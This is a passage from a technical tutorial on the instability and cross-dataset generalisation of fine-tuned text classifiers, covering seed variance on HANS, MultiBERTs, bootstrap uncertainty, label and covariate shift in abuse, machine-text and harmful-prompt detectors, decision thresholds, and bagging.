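| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On the swapped sentences, the average run falls 65 points below its MNLI score, and the standard deviation between runs is 17 points.

Accuracy drops sharply on the passive sentences and barely varies between runs. When the second sentence does not follow from the first, every run still labeled it as following in at least 96% of cases. The runs scored 99% or more on passive pairs where it does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but only because they gave the same answer to nearly every passive pair. Retraining with another seed or taking a vote among the 100 runs would almost certainly not help.

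It is unclear whether this shared failure is structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. MNLI may favor the wrong answer on passives, or the pretrained encoder may make that answer easy to learn. All 100 runs used the same encoder and data, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the spread arises because the training error, as a function of the weights, has many low points that are about equally easy to reach, so small differences at the start of a run determine where it ends up. To reduce the spread, they propose models with stronger built-in biases toward particular rules and training data that covers more constructions. MNLI is far larger than the datasets of a few thousand texts that most teams have, so even a large training set does not prevent this variation if it contains few sentences on which the rules give different answers.

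### Why scores vary more on sets of similar sentences

HANS consists of sentences generated from templates, and this affects the size of the spread. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run is right on text $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. The run's accuracy is the average of $C_i$ over the $N$ texts, and its variance between runs is

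$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

The first term adds up the variances of the results on individual texts. It shrinks as the test set grows, and with two labels it equals the test-set noise $d/2n$ from the previous section. The second term adds up the covariances between texts, which are positive when the runs that are right on one text also tend to be right on another. Adding texts of the same kind doesn't shrink this term, because results on the new texts covary with results on the old ones.

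The 1,000 pairs of swapped sentences in HANS are an extreme case. If each run had an independent 19% chance of being right on each pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81/1000}$, or 1.2 points. The measured standard deviation was 17 points. A run gets many of these pairs right together if it has learned to track who did what to whom, and otherwise gets them all wrong.

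Zhou, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned several models with ten seeds each and split the variance in accuracy on each test set into the two terms. The table shows the square root of each term for the smaller BERT, in points of accuracy.

| Test set | SD between runs | Part from single texts | Part from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres as training | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
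| Reasoning with numbers, natural texts | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning with numbers, generated texts | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| HANS, all types together | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

The figure for HANS is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' 17 points, though much smaller. Almost every run gets half of the HANS pairs right, and the types that vary most make up only a sixth of the set. A standard deviation of 12 points on that sixth contributes 2 points to the standard deviation on the full set. The same runs can therefore look fairly stable or very unstable, depending on how finely a researcher divides the test set.

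Comparing natural and generated texts suggests that HANS overstates the spread a team should expect on an ordinary external dataset. On the number problems with natural texts, most of the variance is noise from individual texts. On MNLI's other genres, the runs vary no more than on the training genres. The seed also had little effect in Piccolo and colleagues' emotion experiment, although they used only three runs. A natural collection mixes many kinds of sentence, so a run's better-than-average results on one kind partly offset its worse-than-average results on another.

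Natural data can still produce large covariances if one kind of text dominates. A dataset of near-identical scam messages, or of complaints written on the same form, would resemble HANS more than MNLI in this respect. Even when a classifier's average external score is stable, its predictions on particular groups of texts, such as passive sentences or posts in one dialect, might vary widely between runs.

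The spread also occurs in models other than BERT. Zhou, Nie and colleagues multiplied each test set's standard deviation by the square root of its size, then divided the result by the same quantity for MNLI. For HANS, this ratio was 11 for the smaller BERT and 15 for the smaller RoBERTa, a model with the same design and much more pretraining text. It was 18 for the larger BERT and 10 for the larger RoBERTa. More pretraining thus reduced the relative instability for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

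### Runs that settle in different regions

McCoy and colleagues only conjectured that their runs had ended in different low points. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 models. They took two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and computed mixtures of the two,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

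for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. They then measured the error of each mixture on 512 MNLI examples. If the error stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same low region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

The researchers first compared the five models that did best on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Mixtures of two good models kept a low error on MNLI, and so did mixtures of two bad ones. Mixtures of a good and a bad model had a higher error than either model alone. They then measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of the 100 models, and used these measurements, with no data from HANS, to sort the models into two clusters.

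| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, mean (SD) | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| Lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, mean (SD) | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |

Juneja and colleagues interpret the clusters as two strategies. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster respond to grammatical structure, but are more likely to wrongly predict that a sentence entails every grammatical unit inside it. The models that did best on constituent pairs tended to be in the bag-of-words cluster. So neither cluster has learned the true rule, and a team that selects runs by their scores on one part of HANS could end up with runs that do worse on another.

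The seed affects more than which of the two basins a model ends up in. Based on the means and standard deviations in the table, the gap between clusters accounts for only about 29% of the variance on the lexical-overlap pairs. The rest is variation within the clusters, nearly all of it in the larger one, where the standard deviation is 11 points.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 models to recognise duplicate questions and again found two clusters, but the clusters' average F1 differed by only 1.2 points (43.6 and 42.4) on an external set of questions with rearranged words. Among 48 models trained to judge grammaticality, one was separate from the rest and did better than all the others on sentences from new sources, but one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

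In the experiment on duplicate questions, models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster late in training, while those near the middle of either cluster moved further into it. Longer training would therefore not move most runs from the smaller cluster to the larger one, but it may be possible to recognise such runs early and stop them.

The basins a run can reach depend on its starting weights. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters and did better on the lexical-overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT would have benefited from more pretraining. BERT's clusters also became less distinct when they trained its output layer alone before training the whole model. This removes much of the randomness in the first updates to the encoder, but it changed the HANS scores only slightly.

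### Whether the validation score helps to choose a run

The two clusters differ by half a percentage point on MNLI, so the internal score was somewhat informative about the external one. Detecting that difference took 9,815 validation examples and 100 runs. On a validation set of 600 texts, half a point is three texts, which is well within the noise.

Among runs that all score well internally, the internal score is usually a poor predictor of external accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT 100 times on MNLI, and scores on the matched set ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between these scores and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The correlation was clearly above zero on a few of their other tests, including one of about 0.4 on MNLI pairs with added spelling errors, which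 are otherwise the same kind of text as the training data.

Part of the reason is that the internal ranking is unreliable. In Zhou, Nie and colleagues' figures for the smaller BERT, noise from single texts makes up more than half of the variance between runs on MNLI. A ranking that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with results on external data, even if better models do better on every dataset.

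A team could instead use some labelled external data to choose a model. Zhou, Nie and colleagues tried this by splitting each external set, using 80% to pick the best saved version from each run and 20% to test it. The average rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on a set of generated number problems. The spread between runs didn't reliably shrink. It fell from 1.57 points to 1.51 on HANS but rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on a test that adds meaningless overlapping words.

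The runs also rank differently on different external tests. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, correlations between scores on different kinds of test were mostly small, and those between HANS and the other tests were between −0.1 and 0.2. A run that does well on one external dataset therefore may not do well on another.

### The pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues started all their runs from one pretrained BERT, but pretraining is also random. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, varying the starting weights and the order of the text, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times per task. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

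| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, pairs where the second sentence does not follow | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed raised the rate of disagreement between runs from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Sellam and colleagues point out that the increase is larger on HANS, at 6.4 percentage points compared with 3.5, but the proportional increase is 55% on both tests. The pretraining seed seems to increase disagreement generally, with a larger effect in percentage points on HANS because runs already disagree more there. Accuracy on these HANS pairs varied over a range of nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

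D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect with five pretrainings of the larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. They also tested for gender stereotypes on a task that involves identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining tended to resemble each other.

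Fine-tuning a downloaded encoder several times shows how much the result depends on the fine-tuning seed, but every run inherits the same quirks from that encoder's pretraining. A weakness that appears in every run might therefore be specific to that copy of BERT rather than common to all BERT models.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how models come to differ during pretraining. It compared text-generating models with 14 to 410 million weights, using five pretraining seeds for each size, and measured how far apart their probabilities for the next word piece were at different points. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply when they began to use context, although each was still getting better at prediction. After that they slowly became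 more alike again. The larger models did so faster, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The MultiBERTs also diverged late and then slowly converged again. Rare words and content words, such as nouns, varied more between seeds than common grammatical words. Fehlauer and colleagues did not fine-tune any classifiers, but their results suggest that pretraining is underspecified too and that a larger encoder may reduce the differences.

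### Measuring uncertainty over runs and texts together

An average external score is uncertain because a team has only a few runs and because it has only a limited number of test texts. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates both kinds of uncertainty at once. It starts from a table that records whether each of $n_s$ runs is right on each of $n_x$ texts, and then works as follows:

1. Draw $n_s$ runs at random from the table, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
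2. Draw $n_x$ texts in the same way.
3. Compute the score of each drawn run on the drawn texts, and average the scores.
4. Repeat this, for instance 1,000 times.

The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates the uncertainty of the original average. For large numbers of runs and texts, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the runs' true scores and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation, from one text to the next, of the share of runs that get it right. Neither term can make up for the other. Take the three invented runs from the first section, which averaged 70 externally with a standard deviation of 8, and suppose that the test set has 500 texts. The runs contribute an error of 4.6 points and the texts at most 2.0, for a total of about 5. Labelling ten times as many texts would lower the total only to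 4.7. Training 12 runs instead of 3 would lower it to 3.1.

To compare two methods, a team applies the procedure to the difference between their average scores. If the methods' runs are paired, for example because both runs in a pair start from the same pretrained model, the team draws each pair together, which removes the variation the two runs share. Otherwise it draws each method's runs separately but still uses the same texts for both. The share of repetitions in which the supposedly better method scores worse serves as the p-value.

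Ignoring the variation from either pretraining seeds or test examples can produce a false finding. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender stereotypes by pretraining on text with swapped pronouns, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and test sentences about 60 occupations. One method appeared to reduce the stereotype measure by about 0.06 more than the other. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

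With only three runs, resampling underestimates the variance from the seeds by a third on average, so the interval will be too narrow. Resampling also requires the texts to be independent draws. If many of them come from one template, a team should resample whole templates, as Sellam and colleagues did with occupations instead of single sentences for their stereotype measure. The interval applies only to texts like those in the test set, so it can't indicate how the same runs would score on a third collection.

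## Why the average score falls on external data

Some failures appear in every run. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' classifiers got the passive sentences wrong. When Piccolo and colleagues tested their fine-tuned encoders on other emotion datasets, scores fell by far more than they varied between seeds. Losses like these depend on how the external dataset differs from the training dataset, and datasets for the same task can differ in several ways at once.

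### How two datasets for the same task can differ

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts, $P(x)$, changes, but a given text $x$ would still get the same label $y$. Under label shift, the share of each label, $P(y)$, changes, but the mix of texts within each label stays the same. Under concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same text can get a different label.

New topics and vocabulary are the usual form of covariate shift. In a training set of posts about elections, "traitor" appears in many attacks, but "noob", a gamers' insult, perhaps never appears. A classifier trained on those posts may miss "uninstall the game, noob" on a gaming forum, even though the original annotators would have called that post aggressive.

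Concept shift occurs when the external dataset defines the label differently from the training dataset. OLID, a dataset of 14,100 tweets, counts untargeted swearing as offensive. Another widely used Twitter dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, marks only racism and sexism. A tweet swearing about a late train is therefore positive in OLID and negative in the other dataset.

Annotators can also apply the same definition differently. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe an example from Davidson and colleagues' dataset of 24,783 tweets. Annotators marked 2,161 tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful because they contained a racial slur, although the writers were using it as a friendly term within the group. Few of the annotators were African American, and none of them knew anything about who had written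 the tweets.

The way researchers collect texts can create shortcuts. Abuse is rare, so they often search for topics that attract it. Waseem and Hovy's search brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and most of those tweets were sexist. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset. When they trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport", it labelled 70% of them abusive, but at most 5% were. Authorship was another possible shortcut, since two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the original dataset and one account had written 99% of the racist ones.

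These shortcuts raise the internal validation score because the held-out tweets come from the same search. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse, the internal macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. This drop is only part of what the classifier gained from the collection method, since they looked for such words only among the 100 most strongly associated with abuse.

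### A different share of positive cases

Label shift can ruin a score even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. Suppose it finds 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a share $\pi$ of all posts is abusive, its precision is

$$\frac{0.80\,\pi}{0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of abusive posts | Precision | F1 for "abusive" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
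| 33% | 89% | 0.84 | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 94% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.47 | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.03 | 95% |

On a site where 1% of posts are abusive, six out of seven posts that the classifier flags are harmless. Accuracy still rises slightly, because most posts are now harmless and the classifier is better at recognising harmless posts. Differences this large in the share of abusive posts are normal. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, but the share in the six datasets they compared is between 10% and 58%.

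The share can also go up. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Jailbreaks make up 55% of its internal test data and 97% of the data in the version that holds out whole sources. Labeling every prompt a jailbreak would be 97% accurate on that second version.

### Cross-dataset tests of abusive-language classifiers

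Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on each of four English Twitter datasets and tested each model on all four. To make the labels comparable, they merged every kind of abuse into one positive label. The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Share of positives | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | **87.6** | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
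| Davidson | 77% | 69.3 | **93.5** | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 32% | 60.5 | 75.6 | **93.4** | 74.5 |
| OLID | 33% | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | **77.4** |

The internal scores, in bold, average 88, and the external ones average 70. But the model trained on OLID scored 14 points higher on Founta's tweets than on its own test set, because Founta's are easier to classify. Comparing models on the same test set is more informative. The OLID model was only 2 points behind the model trained on Founta's own data when both were tested on Founta's tweets, while the Waseem and Hovy model was 41 points behind Davidson's own model on Davidson's test set.

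Swamy and colleagues concluded, mainly from the Davidson dataset, that datasets with more positive examples transfer better. The evidence for this is weak, because OLID has less than half of Davidson's share of positives, yet models trained on the two datasets have average external scores of 75.8 and 76.4. Shared topics explain some of the good results. Searching Founta's dataset for the terms used to collect OLID produced about 6,600 hits, and models trained on either dataset did well on the other.

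Wiegand and colleagues' results suggest that the share of positives doesn't explain the fall in average score. They ran a similar test on six datasets with FastText, a simpler and older classifier than BERT. In the table, "explicit" is the share of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive words, and the last column is the average score on the other five datasets.

| Trained on | Abusive | Explicit | Internal macro-F1 | Average external macro-F1 |
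|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 10% | 77% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 14% | 76% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (various) | 32% | 65% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (various) | 14% | 51% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 35% | 44% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 58% | 33% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

In a comparison by Wiegand and colleagues, the dataset with the smallest share of abusive posts transferred best. The three datasets that transferred best began as random samples, to which their creators added some likely abuse, while the creators of the three that transferred worst chose topics or search terms. Wiegand and colleagues therefore blame topic-based collection for poor transfer, but their comparison can't isolate its effect because the datasets also differ in platform, size and how openly abusive the posts are.

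Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, asked how far transfer between datasets, which researchers still considered an unsolved problem, depends on the model. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate how much of the drop in score on external data comes from changing the dataset and how much from changing the language. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, where it scored a macro-F1 of 0.795, and tested it on MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. The drop on English MLMA measures the dataset effect, and any further drop on French or Arabic measures the language effect. The dataset effect was much larger.

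That dataset effect combines every cause described above. OLID is about one-third offensive, whereas the English part of MLMA is 88% offensive under Ren and colleagues' mapping, which counts every post as offensive unless it is labelled purely "normal". Even posts labelled only "fearful" count. Label shift alone could produce a large drop. A classifier that finds 72% of offensive posts and wrongly flags 13% of the others would get a macro-F1 of 0.80 at OLID's class balance and 0.63 at English MLMA's. On the Arabic part, which is 73% offensive, it would get 0.74. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more for transfer than the distance between languages, but some of that pattern may arise because macro-F1 itself changes with class balance.

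### Holding out whole datasets: machine-written text and harmful prompts

Detectors of machine-written text provide a cleaner test, because whether a person or a program wrote a text does not depend on an annotator's opinion. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, fine-tuned two small encoders on human and machine versions of scientific abstracts, news, product reviews or answers to questions. They then tested each detector on the other kinds of text, keeping the language model and type of prompt the same. Accuracy was nearly perfect on internal test data but fell as low as 57% when detectors trained on abstracts were tested on news, where guessing would give 50% because the classes were balanced. A change of text type alone can therefore cause a very large drop, even if the meaning of the label and the share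 of positives stay the same.

Xia and colleagues then looked for features of the texts that predicted transfer between datasets. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news than those trained on abstracts, and the researchers suspected that the many passive verbs in abstracts caused the difference. However, none of the 80 features they tested correlated significantly with transfer after they corrected for the number of tests.

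In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five encoders on HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. They then tested the encoders on ELI5, which pairs human answers with answers from another model, Mistral-7B. They report accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one.

| Encoder | Internal AUROC | Internal accuracy | External AUROC | External accuracy |
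|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 90% | 0.949 | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 97% | 0.974 | 80% |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 86% | 0.960 | 85% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 95% | 0.958 | 88% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.876 | 57% |

Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's sharp drop in accuracy to HC3's formal style. But 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the change of generator from ChatGPT to Mistral may matter more. Accuracy also understates how well DeBERTa separated human from machine texts. On ELI5, human texts had an average score of 0.85 and machine texts nearly 1.00. DeBERTa still gave the machine text the higher score in most human-machine pairs, but nearly all texts scored above the usual threshold of 0.5.

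Tests of harmful-prompt detectors often combine many datasets, which can hide the drop in score on external data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal values of a language model, without fine-tuning the model itself. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. Three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points. The loss varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

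Eleven of Fomin's datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the dataset. Another classifier could tell the datasets apart with 97% accuracy. This can explain only part of the drop, because scores also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin also tested two fine-tuned DeBERTa detectors made for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model processes. One flagged none of the openly harmful requests and 4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged 99.8% of the attacks but also 82% of harmless prompts. The first detector missed the harmful requests partly because a request for dangerous information is not an injection.

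### Fine-tuned and prompted models on external data

Yuan and colleagues' BOSS benchmark, from *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), was an early attempt to standardise external tests. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it has five tasks, each with one large internal dataset and three external ones. For sentiment, models train on Amazon reviews, and the external tests include DynaSent, whose creators wrote sentences to fool existing classifiers. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises one BOSS result as a positive correlation between internal and external performance. This need not conflict with the near-zero correlation between MNLI and HANS scores in the previous section, because BOSS compared different models, while the MNLI and HANS scores came from runs of a single training recipe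 with almost equal internal scores.

A team without labels for its own data can use a classifier trained elsewhere or prompt a larger model, and more recent studies compare the two. In emotion classification, Piccolo and colleagues' best untrained systems beat two encoders fine-tuned on other datasets. They expect these systems to beat one of the encoders on new datasets too, but showed an advantage over the other only on the datasets they tested.

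For detecting machine-written text, fine-tuning did better than prompting even on external data. In Baidya and colleagues' study, the best result from prompting a commercial model was GPT-4o-mini's AUROC of 0.909 on ELI5, and four of the five encoders trained on HC3 beat it on that dataset. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the gap may have closed. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because a general language model learns from pretraining what anger looks like but has less reason to learn the statistical traces of another model's writing. But the ranking isn't consistent even within machine-text detection. *HACo-Det* (2025), which looked for machine-written passages in jointly written texts, found that fine-tuned detectors generalised worst to a new type of text.

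*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that the larger the fine-tuned model, the better it did on hate-speech datasets it had not trained on. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on many hate-speech datasets, each time leaving out the one used for testing. The resulting models generally beat the same base model with a prompt alone, so prompting doesn't always work better on a new dataset.

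### Training on several sources

A shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another. If a team adds ordinary football tweets to Waseem and Hovy's data, "football" stops predicting abuse, and using it no longer reduces the classifier's training loss. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding tweets in this way, but warn that many of the dataset's other misleading words would remain.

Piccolo and colleagues found indirect evidence that narrow training hurts performance on external data. The strongest public emotion model, as released, was about 6 points behind the best untrained systems. After further fine-tuning on a single dataset, the public models were 8 to 15 points behind on other datasets. This exploratory comparison suggests that fine-tuning on one dataset made the strongest model worse on others.

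Training on more datasets does not guarantee good transfer. Fomin's classifiers trained on 16 datasets at a time and still lost 8 points or more. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only harmless prompts, adding them gives the classifier new shortcuts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the model's internal values that best identified the dataset. These changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

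Much larger gains usually mean that the training data included part of the target dataset. Ren and colleagues trained on OLID combined with half of MLMA and gained 8 to 43 points on the other half, while losing 3 to 4 points on OLID. Those gains are useful to a team with labels from the target dataset, but MLMA was no longer an external dataset.

### Moving the decision threshold

When only the share of positives changes, a team can correct for it without retraining. Suppose one-third of the training data were abusive and the classifier gives a post an 80% probability of abuse. Those are odds of 4 to 1, compared with starting odds of 1 to 2, so the text of the post multiplied the odds by 8. On a site where 1% of posts are abusive, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the corrected odds are 8 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. To flag only posts that are more likely abusive than not, the team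 would have to raise the threshold on the classifier's original probabilities from 50% to 98%. The correction assumes that those probabilities were accurate on the training data and that abusive posts look the same on both sites.

Thresholds also matter when the texts change. DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5. If its scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, after suitable rescaling, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 79%, but Baidya and colleagues measured 57%. Most of the drop in accuracy would then come from a badly placed threshold. The rest comes from errors in how the model ranks the texts, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

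Finding the right threshold usually takes some labelled texts from the new source. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese machine-text detectors, chooses a new threshold for every pair of training and test conditions by maximising recall minus the false-alarm rate on the same labelled samples it uses for evaluation. Its scores therefore reflect an ideal threshold, and a team that has to estimate one from other texts should expect somewhat lower scores. A fixed threshold is riskier, because the best threshold can vary widely between datasets, as it did across the held-out datasets in Fomin's tests. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 on all of them cut false alarms on harmless prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, but also cut the share of jailbreaks found from 71% to 60%.

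### Choosing models on external data

A small labelled sample from the target can also help a team choose among existing models. In Swamy and colleagues' table, the best of the three models trained elsewhere for each test set scores 78 on average, compared with 70 for all three and 88 for models trained on the target dataset. Always choosing the best outside model would therefore close over 40% of the gap. A team would do a little worse in practice, because that figure comes from picking the winners after seeing the test scores. But some differences are large enough that a few hundred labelled tweets would reveal them, such as the 23 points between the best and worst outside models on Davidson's data.

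The gains are smaller if all the candidates were trained on the same data: Zhou, Nie and colleagues gained 3 points on HANS this way. The chosen model may also not be the best one for a third dataset. Fomin compared classifiers that read the language model's internal values at different layers and positions in the prompt. Choosing the layer by average accuracy on held-out datasets raised that average only from 81.8% to 82.3%. Moving to a later position raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on one dataset of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of attacks hidden in emails. A team should therefore choose a model using data from the setting where it will use the classifier, since a different model may do best on other external datasets.

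### The part that comes from different labels

No remedy can make one classifier agree with two conflicting sets of labels. Suppose two annotation schemes, A and B, each with the labels "yes" and "no", disagree on a share $q$ of the texts in the external dataset. On each of those texts, any answer is wrong under one scheme or the other. Counting errors on these same texts under both schemes gives

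$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \ge q.$$

If schemes A and B assign different labels to a fraction $q$ of the external examples, a classifier that has learned scheme A perfectly will have an error rate of exactly $q$ under scheme B. If $q$ is 15%, its external accuracy is 85%, and better optimisation or more data labelled under scheme A can't raise it. A model can do better only by labelling some examples differently from scheme A, which usually requires a description of scheme B or some examples labelled under it.

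It is hard to tell how much of a measured drop comes from $q$. Swamy and colleagues ran their OLID classifier on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and it called 57% of the sexist ones "not offensive". Those make up about 15% of all the tweets. Many sexist remarks contain no offensive words, so OLID's annotators might have agreed with the classifier, which would mean that the label has changed. But OLID also seems to contain few sexist tweets, with only 55 matches for a list of sexist terms, so the classifier may not have learned to recognise sexism. In that case, the drop comes from a change in the texts.

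A team could separate the two by having its own annotators relabel a sample of the external texts under the original guidelines. The share of labels that differ from the published ones estimates $q$, but it also includes ordinary inconsistency between annotators. With 200 texts and a true difference of 15%, the standard error is 2.5 points, small enough to show whether most of a 20-point drop comes from the labels.

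## What voting over several models can and cannot correct

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models, its members, into one. Correct predictions can outvote wrong ones when the members err on different texts, but not when they all err on the same texts. How much an ensemble helps on an external dataset therefore depends more on whether its members err on the same texts than on how many errors they make.

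### Bagging step by step

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". It starts from a training set of $n$ labelled examples:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a member on this resample. For a BERT classifier that means a complete fine-tuning run, usually with its own seed.
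3. Repeat both steps until there are $M$ members.
4. Give each new text to all the members and combine their predictions.

The chance that a given example never comes up in $n$ draws is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

so each resample holds about 63% of the distinct examples. With 5,400 training posts, a member sees about 3,400 of them. Breiman also tried resamples of twice the size, which leave out only 14%, and accuracy did not improve.

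The examples a member didn't train on can serve as its validation set. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook chapter *Random Forests* recommends evaluating the whole ensemble in a similar way, by scoring each training example using only the members that didn't train on it. This gives almost the same error estimate as cross-validation. For neural networks, Breiman instead suggested deciding when to stop training by testing each member on the full original training set. That looks risky for BERT, which can memorise the 63% of that set it trained on.

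Bagging only helps if the training procedure is unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can change the model a lot. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, are unstable. When Breiman bagged 50 of them, the error rate fell by 6% to 77%, depending on the dataset. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, are stable, and bagging 100 of them left the error rate unchanged on all six datasets Breiman tried. The most similar example is in 63% of the resamples, so most of the models copy the same label as a single classifier would. Bagging can even make stable methods slightly worse, because each model learns from fewer distinct examples.

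Fine-tuned BERT models vary enough between runs to give bagging some variance to reduce. But each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the distinct examples, which may make each member less accurate when the dataset has only a few thousand texts. A seed ensemble avoids this problem because its members all train on the same full dataset and differ only in the random seed.

Bagging imitates drawing fresh training sets, but it resamples a single collection. If that collection contains no insults from gaming forums, no resample will contain any. Resampling also preserves shortcuts. In the earlier swear-word example, 54 of 5,400 training posts contradicted the rule. A resample would contain about 34 different posts from those 54, some more than once, and the rule would still hold for about 99% of each model's training posts.

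### Hard and soft voting

In hard voting, each member casts one vote for its preferred label. If $h_m(x)$ is the label that member $m$ gives to text $x$, the ensemble's answer is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[h_m(x) = k\right],$$

the label $k$ with the most votes. Soft voting adds up the members' probabilities instead:

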